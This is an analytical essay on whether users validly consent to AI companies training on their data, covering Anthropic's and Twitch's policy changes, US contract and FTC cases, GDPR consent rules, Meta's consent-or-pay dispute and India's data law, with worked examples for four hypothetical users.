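In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic describes the change in how it uses conversations for training as "giving users the choice" and tells users that they always control the setting. It says the data will make its safety systems more accurate and help future models get better at coding and reasoning. Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up and could change their answer later. Anthropic would not use deleted conversations for future training.

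In mid-September 2025, the law firm Goldfarb told its clients in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* that existing users had to choose a setting by 28 September. The deadline later moved, and Anthropic's page now gives 8 October, 41 days after the announcement. After that date, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* objects to the design of the pop-up. A dark pattern is an interface that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The "Accept" button was large and black, while the "Not now" button was faint. The training switch was small, already on, and accompanied by the words "You can help". The Decoder thinks this design encouraged people to accept without thinking, and that it breaks European rules on consent.

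The two accounts hardly disagree about the facts. Anthropic let people refuse training and keep using Claude, so nobody had to accept training because they depended on Claude. Someone like Ben could have refused by moving one switch, and he would have kept the 30-day retention period. So if he had chosen Claude because it didn't train on his code, he could have kept nearly all of what he chose it for.

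It is doubtful whether people who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch consented to training. Everyone had to accept the new terms to continue, and the same click settled whether their conversations could be used for training. Someone who clicked to dismiss the pop-up and get back to work resembles Ezra, who said yes to what he thought was a question about whether he was warm. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by leaving the switch unset and making people choose. It would have lost only the conversations of people who, when asked directly, said no or did not answer.

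The Decoder also wrote that anyone who didn't opt out by the deadline would be allowing training. Anthropic describes it slightly differently, saying that people who ignored the pop-up couldn't use Claude again until they answered. So Anthropic didn't treat silence as agreement, which is better than binding people to new terms just because they keep using the service. But some people must have reached the deadline in the middle of a task, which is a bad time to read about data retention.

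Under the rule about resumed chats, Anthropic did not apply the new terms to old conversations unless the user returned to them. If Ben had kept one long conversation about a client's project for a year and then added a message after the change, the new terms would seem to cover the whole conversation, including code he had pasted in when Anthropic did not train by default. The users who rely most on their stored history are the most likely to resume old chats. They could avoid this effect by switching training off or starting a new chat, if they knew about the rule.

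Keeping a conversation for five years instead of 30 days leaves about 60 times as long for a leak to expose it. A single switch controlled both training and retention, so users couldn't allow training without also letting Anthropic keep their chats for years, although they could delete chats one by one.

According to ConductAtlas' *No sale of personal data targeted advertising opt out*, Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 12 January 2026 still allows training unless users opt out, with the same exceptions for flagged chats and feedback. Anthropic used to ask users to opt in.

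### Twitch's new licence in 2026

Streamers depend heavily on Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site, because they can save their videos but can't take their audience with them if they leave. PPC Land's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* cites a February 2026 opinion from France's competition authority, which examined Twitch and other platforms and found that 80% of video creators had weak or very weak bargaining power.

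On 12 August 2026 Twitch announced a setting that lets streamers stop Amazon from training generative AI on their channels. The setting allowed training by default, and it covers streams, recorded videos, clips, chat, and the pictures and text on the channel page. Within hours, nearly 14,000 people had voted for a comment demanding that Twitch ask for permission first, according to Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams*.

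Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, explained in a live session why streamers have to opt out of AI training rather than opt in. "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training*. His remark doesn't quite prove that streamers object, because people also leave settings alone out of inertia. But inertia also keeps the setting on, so the fact that a streamer hasn't opted out is very weak evidence that they agree.

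Eight days later, Warren Pandiscia, who has streamed on Twitch for about ten years and has more than 900 followers, sued Twitch and Amazon in a federal court in California. He wants to represent every creator whose content Amazon used for AI training without consent. His claims are for breach of contract, breach of an implied contract, unjust enrichment and violation of California's unfair competition law. He did not sue for copyright infringement, because Twitch streams aren't registered with the US Copyright Office.

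Pandiscia alleges that Twitch rewrote its contract on the day it announced the setting. The old terms let Twitch use streamers' content "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services". The new ones let it use the content in connection with the business of Twitch "and/or its affiliates", which include Amazon. Twitch also mentioned generative AI in its privacy notice for the first time. Pandiscia says that Twitch sent no email and showed no pop-up about any of this.

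He argues that Twitch would not have needed the new wording if the old terms had already allowed the training. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies also reword contracts to remove doubt. Twitch could argue that supplying content to Amazon was a way of monetising its services, but few streamers would have understood the old clause that way.

His best point may be that Twitch promised, in both versions of its privacy notice, not to weaken the protection of personal information it already held unless the people affected agreed. If Amazon trained on streams from before August under the new wording, Twitch seems to have broken that promise. Twitch might reply that the promise covers personal information and not videos, but a video of someone talking to a camera contains their face and voice.

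Pandiscia also relies on a clause that ended Twitch's licence when a streamer deleted a video or closed the account. The clause had exceptions, but AI training was not one of them. Training could make the right to end the licence nearly worthless, because deleting a video does little once a model has been trained on it.

The weakest part of the case is the evidence of what Amazon did. In 2024 an interviewer asked Minton whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models, and he answered "Yeah, for sure", but he described the work as prototyping. When users asked in August 2026 whether Amazon had already trained on their content, he said he didn't know. Pandiscia alleges only that he believes Twitch content is among the "proprietary" data that Amazon says it used, and doesn't allege that any particular stream went into Nova Reel, Amazon's video model.

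Pandiscia has opted out and kept his channel, so his dependence on Twitch didn't stop him from refusing future training. Refusing is harder for viewers who chat on someone else's stream, because that streamer's setting determines whether Amazon may train on what they write. They can refuse only by not chatting. Some users have also reported that the setting turned back on by itself.

In late August neither company had responded to the suit, and the court had not yet assigned a judge. The setting was still on by default in September, according to LiveReacting's *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026).

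### Change clauses and illusory promises

Nearly every online contract has a clause that lets the company change the terms. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such a contract because of an old rule that each side must give or promise something in return. If a company can drop its promise whenever it likes, the promise is "illusory" and doesn't count, so no contract exists.

A federal appeals court applied this rule on 11 August 2026 in a case brought by Kaitlyn Trimble, who paid rent on her Maryland apartment through an online portal run by a software company, Entrata. She says Entrata charged a "convenience fee" of about $7 or $8 on each of six payments, $43.55 in total. She filed a class action to recover the fees, and Entrata asked the court to send her to arbitration.

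Each time a tenant visited Entrata's portal, she accepted the current version of its terms. Entrata announced changes on the portal itself, so she could not find out whether the terms had changed without accepting them. Judge Thacker (2026), in *Kaitlyn Trimble v. Entrata, Inc*, wrote for two of the three judges that Trimble's decision to visit the portal to pay her rent was "no choice at all". Because Entrata could change the agreement in this way, its own promise to arbitrate was illusory under Maryland law, and there was no agreement to arbitrate.

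Trimble had ticked a box accepting the terms before she could pay. The majority thought this made no difference because the terms already bound her. Entrata argued that each payment was a separate contract, that new terms couldn't affect her unless she came back, and that she could pay by cheque. The majority answered that a contract with "versions" is a single continuing agreement.

Judge Rushing dissented. She read the clause as applying new terms only to later visits, so Entrata had to keep its promise to arbitrate any dispute about an earlier payment. Even if the clause allowed retroactive changes, she thought the promise was real because Entrata was bound until the customer chose to return. She accepted that binding people before they can read the terms may be unfair, but did not think this made the promise empty. She also noted that another federal court had found the same terms valid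 under Utah law.

Rushing's narrow point is strong, since Entrata's promise did bind it between visits. But the promise was of little use to a tenant who had to pay rent again the next month and couldn't find out beforehand whether it still held. On his blog, Eric Goldman calls any clause that allows changes without actual notice "toxic" for the whole contract. He adds that Entrata could easily have avoided the problem by asking tenants to accept the current terms each time they paid.

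The phrase "no choice at all" reflects the judges' concern that tenants could not see new terms before accepting them, not a concern about their need to pay rent. If Entrata had sent an email a month in advance, its clause would probably have survived, however hard it was to pay another way. Maryland law requires advance notice that gives the other side a chance to end the contract before a change takes effect. The court had explained this in an earlier decision, Johnson v. Continental Finance (2025), in which a credit card company had reserved the right to change any term.

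The six AI services that Pandit and colleagues studied all give 30 days' notice of new terms, so they would probably pass this test. Ben would have a chance to end the contract, but doing so would cost him $1,620. The rule also varies by state. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Finds Unilateral Change in Terms Provision Rendered the Arbitration Agreement* (2025) notes that the judges in Johnson limited their ruling to Maryland and said other states were free to disagree.

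The rule can also hurt users. Suppose Ben's provider had promised never to train on his code and had also reserved the right to change any term without notice. By the reasoning in Trimble, the provider could argue that its promise was never binding. That argument helps a user trying to escape an arbitration clause, but Ben wants the court to enforce the promise. He would do better to argue that the change clause can't be used to change the promise, or that the promise misled him.

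### Accepting new terms during a lawsuit

Emily Wu's case shows that updated terms can reach a lawsuit already under way. According to *Good News for Businesses* (Yankwitt, 2025), an Uber driver let her out in the middle of a street, where another car hit her. She sued Uber in November 2020. Almost two months after she served the complaint, Uber emailed millions of customers to say that it was updating its terms, including its arbitration agreement and the rules for bringing a dispute. Wu opened the email. Soon afterwards she opened the app, where a pop-up linked to the new terms, and she ticked the box and clicked "confirm".

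The new terms required arbitration of personal injury claims, including claims that arose before the customer accepted the terms. Wu's lawyers argued that Uber had broken the professional rule that restricts lawyers from contacting people who have their own lawyer, and that she had never validly agreed to the terms. In November 2024 New York's highest court held, over a strong dissent, that she had to arbitrate.

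Wu's dependence on Uber can't explain why she clicked. Hardly anyone would give up the right to sue over a serious injury just to order a car, so she almost certainly didn't realise what she was accepting. Scanlon's software update is a good comparison, since no one has reason to expect a routine pop-up to affect a lawsuit that is already under way. In Uber's favour, its email did mention disputes against Uber, and Wu had a lawyer she could have asked. The court put the risk of not reading on her, as courts have long done with paper contracts.

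Cleo, an app that lends small sums until payday, asked two customers to agree to its terms while they were suing it. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI, Inc* (Mehalchick, 2026), the plaintiffs said that Cleo's fees amounted to annual interest of up to 986%. Cedric Lenox and Jed Reifer had joined the suit by January 2024. In 2025, each opened the app and found a screen telling them to "Read some legal stuff to keep using Cleo". Both clicked a large "I agree" button below the full terms, next to a sentence that mentioned arbitration and the loss of class action rights.

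The judge put their claims on hold and sent them to arbitration. A third plaintiff, Mark Cave, had seen only an older screen that didn't tell users what would count as agreeing, so his claims could stay in court. Proskauer reports that Cleo has appealed the part of the ruling about Cave.

Cleo's screen was much better than Uber's in one respect, because it named the rights users would lose. But Cleo made access depend on accepting the new terms, and people who borrow small sums until payday may have few other places to borrow. Cave kept his right to go to court because he never clicked on the new screen. The customers who needed the app most were the most likely to open it and so to lose that right.

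### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a company for unfair or deceptive conduct even if the contract is valid. In a February 2024 post on its *Technology Blog*, the FTC wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and disclose this only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms of service or privacy policy", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). The agency also criticised companies that attract customers with privacy promises and then break them, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Says If You Want to Use Data In a New Way* (2024).

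The FTC has acted on this principle before. In 2004, it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them. In 2023, it settled a similar case with the genetic testing company 1Health, which had changed its privacy policy retroactively.

Security Boulevard's *TEGWAR, AI and the FTC* adds that a clause treating continued use as consent may not be enough when people can see the new terms only by using the site. Trimble was in that position. The article also considers a company that lets people stay only if they agree to new uses of data it already holds. Even if the company were completely open about the change, its customers would have to give up control of their old data to keep the service.

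Anthropic's change mostly avoids the FTC's objection, since the company told users by email and pop-up and did not apply the change to conversations they didn't resume. Twitch's change, as Pandiscia describes it, comes much closer to what the FTC objected to. But the FTC's post was a warning about how the agency might use its powers, and companies can't be sure whether later commissioners will take the same view. The post also targets changes that companies hide, which doesn't describe a provider that plainly tells Ben to accept training or close his account.

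### A checklist for judging a change

Courts and the FTC mainly ask whether users knew about a change. The six questions below also cover what users would lose by refusing it. Users who never learned of a change haven't agreed to it, whatever the answers to the other questions. If users can't refuse a change, time to leave and the ability to export their data can partly make up for that, because users then lose less by leaving.

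- Did the provider actually tell users? People can't refuse a change, or prepare for it, if they don't know about it. An email or pop-up should state the main effect in plain words. Wu received an email, but as Yankwitt describes it, a customer would have had to work out that the new terms could move an existing lawsuit.
- Does the change leave past events alone? Nobody can go back and act differently in the light of new terms. Wu's accident and Cleo's fees were already in the past when the companies changed the rules for disputes about them. A company that wants someone to give up an existing claim should ask about that claim separately, and go through the person's lawyer if they have one.
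- Can users refuse and keep the service? If they can, their answer shows what they think of the clause and not how much they would lose by leaving. Providers can't offer this for every term, because a company can't run thousands of versions of its liability clause and may have to raise its prices. Training use is different, since Anthropic and Twitch both continue to serve people who refuse it. The choice should also be easy to notice, with nothing selected in advance. (European law has its own rule about refusing without detriment.)
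- Do users have time to leave? Most of Ben's $900 switching cost is working time, which he might find over two months but not in a week when he has a deadline. Anthropic gave people 41 days in the end. OpenAI gave about two weeks before it retired GPT-4o, which is very little for someone whose business runs on it.
- Can users take their data with them? A provider that blocks exports makes it more expensive to refuse its own terms. In the earlier example, an export block accounted for $500 of what Ben would lose by leaving. Exports help some users much more than others. A streamer can download ten years of videos and still lose every follower, and Chloe's chat history isn't her companion.
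- Does existing content stay under the old terms? As with Ben's old conversations, the provider received it on those terms, so a user who stays has not thereby agreed to training on what they wrote before. If the provider wants old content, it should ask for it separately and treat silence as a refusal. Under Anthropic's rule, old chats stay out unless the user resumes them, and it would be better if only the new messages counted.

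## Freely given consent in European data protection law

In the European Union (EU), whether a user had alternatives is part of the legal meaning of consent, while American courts consider it mainly when someone claims that a contract is unconscionable. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. It allows them to process personal data only on one of six legal bases, including consent. A provider that relies on consent must be able to prove that the user could have refused.

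### What "freely given" requires

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Article 7 requires a company to be able to prove that someone consented, and to keep its request for consent clearly separate from other matters. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need.

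Under Recital 42, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, people don't consent freely if they are "unable to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment". Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if a company bundles consent for separate purposes, or makes a service depend on consent that the service doesn't need. Recital 43 also rules out consent as a legal basis where there is a "clear imbalance" of power, with public authorities as the main example.

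Ben's provider tells him to accept training or close his account. His consent would probably fail under both recitals, because refusing would cost him $1,620 and the assistant can write code without training on his code. He doesn't have to show that the provider promised him anything. The programmer who signs up on the day the terms change has the same protection, although her consent was valid under the baseline test.

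A company can break these rules even if its customers hardly depend on it and would lose little by leaving. In June 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined the electronics retailer Elkjøp NOK 20 million, about €1.8 million, over forced consent in its loyalty club, though few people would suffer much without a loyalty card. In *I told them forced consent was unlawful*, the privacy campaigner Hanff (2026) writes that he had warned the company five years earlier.

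Dependence still matters, because it makes detriment and imbalance easier to prove. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, discusses this in detail in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024). The opinion concerns large online platforms that ask for consent to behavioural advertising, which is based on a profile of what someone does online. Its factors for judging an imbalance of power include how far the user relies on the service, the company's position in the market, whether the service is aimed at children, and lock-in from things users can't take with them, such as followers, contacts or saved content.

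The EDPB also thinks the loss can be worse for users of a platform that at first asked for neither consent nor payment. It warns that a company may be exploiting an imbalance of power if it attracts users with a free service, lets their reliance grow and then makes them choose between paying and giving up their data. Chloe's attachment to her app would therefore count even though it formed after she signed up, whereas an American court would judge unconscionability as of the time she made the contract.

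A good rival lowers Ben's exit cost, but the EDPB holds in its opinion that consent isn't free merely because another company offers a similar service without the extra processing. Otherwise, a company's compliance would depend on what its competitors did. Competitors still matter when the board assesses the imbalance of power, because it asks whether users feel they have no realistic alternative.

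### Meta v. Bundeskartellamt

The leading case began with Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. In 2019 it objected that Facebook's terms made people let the company combine their Facebook data with data about their activity on other websites and apps. Meta took the authority to court, and the German judges referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 4 July 2023.

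The Court of Justice of the EU held that users can validly consent to data processing by a dominant company. But dominance is "an important factor" in whether their consent was free, and the company has to prove that it was (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*). The judges reasoned that dominance can leave users unable to refuse without detriment and can help a company impose conditions that aren't necessary for its service.

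The Court said that for users to have a real choice, they must be free to refuse each unnecessary kind of processing without giving up the whole service. The company must therefore offer an equivalent alternative without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Users should also be able to consent separately to the processing of data about their activity on Facebook and data about their activity elsewhere, because the two differ so much. Anthropic's single switch for both training and five-year retention would be hard to defend under this rule if the company relied on consent.

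This ruling largely settles which baseline applies in Europe. In the philosophical debate, Ben's provider threatened him only if he was entitled to keep the service without the training clause. Under the Court's reasoning he is, though possibly for a fee, as long as the provider serves him and relies on his consent. The provider can still close its business or raise its prices for everyone, but it can't use the risk of losing the service to get permission for something the service doesn't need.

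### Consent or pay

The phrase about a fee caused a long dispute. Meta had relied first on its contract with users, and then on legitimate interests, as its legal basis for personalised advertising. In November 2023 it gave European users a choice between consenting and paying a monthly subscription, initially €9.99 on the web, for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. This choice became known as "consent or pay". Adrian Kuenzler's *Meta's peculiar acumen* interprets the Court's decision as allowing dominant social media companies to charge people who reject the processing.

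The EDPB accepted that the ruling doesn't prohibit such models in principle, but concluded that in most cases a large platform won't obtain valid consent if users can only consent or pay. The Court's remark mainly addressed conditionality, and a company must also avoid causing detriment. A user who refuses to consent and doesn't pay loses the service, and may lose contacts or professional opportunities with it. The board recommends a free third option with advertisements that use little or no personal data. It doesn't require platforms to be free, but a company that offers only a paid alternative has to justify the fee and make sure the fee doesn't effectively prevent people from refusing consent.

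Suppose Ben's provider offered to leave his code out of training for an extra $240 a year. Training costs him $200, so he would accept it rather than pay. His acceptance would show that the clause costs him less than $240, while his acceptance of the present terms shows only that it costs him less than $1,620. If the clause cost him $500, he would pay the fee. So under the Court's rule, a dependent user faces pressure equal to the fee, and a provider can restore the old pressure by setting a very high fee.

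A fee for refusing training would also be hard to call necessary, because the six services that Pandit and colleagues studied charge nothing extra to people who opt out. Ben also already pays for his assistant. An advertising company has a better argument for a fee, because people who refuse personalised advertisements bring in less money.

The European Commission took up the dispute under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on very large platforms designated as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers need users' consent to combine personal data across their services, and must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, according to its *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*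 (2025), from the Society for Computers and Law, explains that the choice between full consent and a subscription didn't give users that alternative.

The fine covered only March to November 2024, when Meta added a free version with less personalised advertisements. The Commission was still assessing that version when it announced the fine, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. When the Commission published its full decision, it wrote that Meta's breach was possibly "ongoing". *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* quotes that remark and objects that the Commission seems willing to ignore the economic harm it causes companies. This is a fair concern for services that depend on advertising, since someone has to pay for them. But it justifies a modest fee better than it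 justifies a choice that makes almost everyone consent.

Meta challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in July 2025, according to *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*. In December 2025, Meta committed to letting people choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less data for less personalised ones. According to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), this is the first such choice on Meta's social networks.

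Regulators have since paid more attention to how companies present a choice. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form in September 2026, cover systems that recommend content on online platforms. Under them, platforms should present the profiling and non-profiling options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and stop collecting data for profiling while someone has chosen the non-profiling option. The guidelines don't cover AI training, but a training setting that is on by default would fail a similar standard.

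### How often people accept

The design of a cookie notice can greatly change how many people accept tracking. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The experiments varied the notice's position, wording and type of choice. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The paper estimates that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies if websites asked about each purpose and left every box unticked.

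*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with 40 participants in which removing the refuse button from the first page of the consent notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the direction of the effect fits the larger experiments.

In *Paying for Privacy*, Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera (2024) examined leading European news publishers that make readers either accept tracking or pay. Most readers accepted tracking and few paid. The publishers' traffic didn't fall, and the researchers estimated that publishers could raise their revenue by about 16% by offering this choice instead of an ordinary consent notice, because they could track more people.

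These results suggest that many people who accept under consent or pay would have refused if refusing were free and easy. They don't show that everyone who accepts objects to tracking. Ana, who puts the harm from training at $10 a year, would sensibly accept it to avoid any larger fee, and some people leave consent boxes unticked out of inertia, not because they object. Most visitors can do without any particular news site, so the studies show how prices and layout affect people who aren't very dependent. A company that cites its acceptance rate as proof of free consent would need to show what people did when refusing was free.

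### Training without consent

Providers can avoid these rules by relying on a legal basis other than consent. Article 6(1)(f) lets them process personal data if the processing is necessary for a legitimate interest and the rights and interests of the people concerned don't override that interest. People can object under Article 21, but the provider may continue if it has compelling grounds. If the processing is for direct marketing, the provider must stop when someone objects.

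Pandit and colleagues noted that opt-outs from AI training in Europe often rely on this basis. If Anthropic was relying on it, the consent rules that The Decoder cited against the company's pop-up don't apply directly, and The Decoder's complaint has to rest on the GDPR's general duties of fairness and transparency.

In the Bundeskartellamt case, the Court of Justice held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, so their interests override the company's. It accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest but doubted that this could justify Meta's processing, given its scale and its effect on users, particularly children. Training AI on user data is a way of improving a product, so this reasoning seems to weaken providers' case for doing it without consent.

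In December 2024 the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can, depending on the case, be a legal basis for developing AI models. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its models on the public posts of adult European users from 27 May. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training.

On 23 May 2025 the court refused. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose and no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it, because training needs huge amounts of data that nobody can fully anonymise. In weighing the two sides, the judges relied on the fact that the posts were already public and search engines could find them. They also considered that Meta had told users about its plans and said it would remove identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make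 their posts private. The judges found no breach of the DMA, because Meta wasn't matching up particular people's data across its services.

The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so the court made only a preliminary assessment. The ruling also offers limited support for training on private conversations, because people who post publicly on Facebook expect strangers to read their posts, while Ben's client code and Chloe's evening conversations are confidential. Neither Ben nor Chloe could have protected themselves by changing who can see a post.

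Chloe has further protection because she talks about her health. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data on health, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. The Cologne judges didn't regard the sensitive details in public posts as a reason to stop Meta, but a companion app encourages users to share such details in private. Its provider would probably need Chloe's explicit, freely given consent.

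The EU may change these rules. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, unless another law requires consent or people's interests override the company's. People would get an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also allow some leftover sensitive data in AI training if the company had taken steps to avoid and remove it. Chloe's health details are a large part of what she tells the app, so it would be strange to treat them as leftover data.

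The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Under this position, a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking about cookies again. In June the Council had removed a plan for signals that would automatically send a person's choices to websites, and 19 organisations later asked for its return (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). The European Parliament had no position when the Council agreed its text, and the GDPR's existing rules continue to apply until both agree on a law.

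The EDPB is also consulting on how developers may collect data from the web. Its draft guidelines advise them to avoid sites that use technical signals to block scraping (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). This lets a website owner refuse in advance with one file, whereas a chatbot user has to find the opt-out setting in each service.

### Whether an opt-out protects dependent users better

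Whether an opt-out is weaker than consent or pay depends on whether the user notices the choice and on what refusing costs. An opt-out treats silence as permission, but a user who objects usually keeps the service without paying, which consent or pay doesn't allow. The table uses the earlier figures for Ben, who reads the terms, and for people like Chloe, judged by their considered view of the app. It assumes that only one in ten people like Chloe finds the opt-out, and that they pay the $240 fee when the provider asks them directly.

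| Rule on training | Ben, first year | People like Chloe, first year |
|---|---|---|
| No way to refuse | $4,600 | −$290 |
| Free opt-out in the settings | $4,800 | −$171 |
| Consent or pay, $240 a year | $4,600 | $660 |
| Off unless the user turns it on | $4,800 | $900 |

For Ben, the opt-out works as well as proper consent and better than consent-or-pay. People like Chloe do much better with a choice they can't overlook, even a paid one, than with a free opt-out that most of them miss, provided they can afford to pay. Both groups do best when training is off by default and refusing is free, which is roughly what the GDPR requires of a provider that relies on consent. If the opt-out were easy enough to find that nine in ten people like Chloe found it, they would average $781, more than they would get by paying.

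An objection also has to come in time, because it can't undo earlier training. A default of no training avoids this problem.

In principle, the legitimate interests basis has one advantage for users because the company must weigh their interests and regulators can check the result. The outcome therefore doesn't depend entirely on what a tired or attached person clicked. This resembles the argument for judging people's options instead of their consent. In practice, the company does the weighing first and has an obvious reason to find in its own favour. Users' dependence should count against the company in that weighing, because an easy way to object is less useful to people who don't know they need it.

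Individual consent also has limits that better design won't fix. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which industry practitioners often relied on other legal bases for data they had already collected, because they couldn't go back and ask for consent. The paper proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people learn about a proposed use of data, hear from those involved and decide on behalf of everyone affected. One of its two scenarios is training generative AI.

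An assembly could refuse a clause without any member risking the loss of the service alone, and it could consider people who appear in someone else's chats. But Kyi and colleagues propose a design that still needs testing. It is also unclear what an assembly's approval would mean for someone who strongly disagreed, so Chloe would still need a way to refuse for herself.

### India's narrower list

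India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general legitimate-interests basis. A company needs either consent, under section 6, or one of the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). These uses are specific, and include medical emergencies, some state services, legal duties and certain purposes of employment. A company may also use data that someone voluntarily gave it for a stated purpose, unless the person objects. This would let a chatbot company use a person's question to answer it, but hardly to train a model.

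Consent in India must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks a user for her medical details and access to her phone contacts. Even if she agrees to both, her consent counts only for the medical service, because the app doesn't need her contacts. By the same reasoning, Chloe's acceptance of a single bundled contract would let her provider run the companion but not train on what she says to it, and she wouldn't have to prove that she was attached to the app.

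In other ways the Act protects dependent users less than the GDPR does. It has no counterpart to Recital 43's rule about a clear imbalance of power, and section 6 makes people who withdraw their consent bear the consequences. A provider might ask for consent to training separately and then argue that losing the service is one of those consequences. The requirement that consent be "unconditional" counts against that argument, but the courts will decide how much protection it gives.

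The Act also doesn't apply to personal data that people have published themselves, so an Indian user would have had less protection than a German one against Meta's training on public posts. It has an exemption for research too, which AI companies may try to use. The government's November 2025 rules gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties, so there is little experience yet of how AI providers manage without legitimate interests as a legal basis.

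## Reaching a verdict on four users, and what follows from it

The tests form a sequence of six questions. They work best on one clause at a time, because someone can validly accept the data processing an assistant needs to reply to them without validly accepting the use of their data for training. A Seoul court drew a similar line in June 2026. Customers of the payment service Kakao Pay had agreed that it could use their data to identify them and settle their bills. The court held that this consent didn't cover sending the data to another company to help score how likely Apple's customers were to have enough money, as Sung reports in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (2026).

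1. Did the user agree to this clause? If they neither knew about it nor had a fair chance to notice it, the provider has no consent to rely on.
2. How much does the user depend on the service, and why? The exit cost shows how bad a clause they would put up with, and the cause shows whether anyone is to blame for that.
3. Is the proposal a threat or an offer, compared with what the user is entitled to? A threat invalidates consent if the user has no reasonable way to resist it.
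4. Do the options serve the user well enough, by their own considered judgement?
5. Does the provider take unfair advantage of the user?
6. Would a court or regulator accept the agreement? The answer shows what the user can do about a bad clause, not whether the provider has a moral permission.

Either a threat or bad options can invalidate consent. Dependence alone can't, and unfairness probably can't either, though unfairness is a reason to look more closely at how the provider got the agreement.

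| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to training use? | Only if the switch was easy to notice | Yes | Yes, bundled with the service | Yes |
| Dependence | Slight | High, mostly because the product is good | High, from attachment and habit | High, from his university's rule |
| Threat or offer | Offer | Threat if he is entitled to the old terms, otherwise an offer | Offer | Threat, by the university |
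| Options | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Fairness | Fair | Slightly unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| American court | Would probably enforce | Would probably enforce, after proper notice | Would probably enforce | Would probably enforce |
| Consent under the GDPR | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Verdict on running the service | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Verdict on training use | Valid if the switch was easy to notice | Invalid if he is entitled to the old terms, otherwise valid | Invalid | Invalid |

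Ana's provider trains on her chats unless she turns a switch off, and she has never looked for it. If the sign-up page showed the switch, she had a fair chance to turn it off, like the gym member who had a fair chance to collect his shoes, and a harm of $10 a year is too small to require asking her separately. If the switch was three menus deep, she agreed to the service but not to the training.

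Dev's case is easier than it looks because both accounts give the same answer. The university's rule makes him accept training or fail. That is a threat if the university has no authority to demand training, and it also leaves him with only poor options.

The GDPR row is the same for all four users, because Ana never made an active choice and the other three couldn't refuse without losing the service. This makes the European rule simple to apply, but a regulator with a small staff would still need to know that Chloe's complaint is more serious than Ana's.

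### Where the two accounts disagree

If Ben's provider promised him the old terms, his acceptance fails the baseline test, because refusing would leave him $1,620 worse off than the provider had promised. But it easily passes the welfare test, because he comes out $4,600 ahead in the first year and has a good rival to turn to.

The baseline account gives the better reason here. The programmer who signs up on the day the terms change has options about as good as Ben's, so a test based only on options should treat them alike. But Ben has a complaint that she lacks, and only the promise explains it. His switching cost doesn't explain it, because the service is worth $720 a year more to him than the rival, so he would accept a $200 clause even if switching were free.

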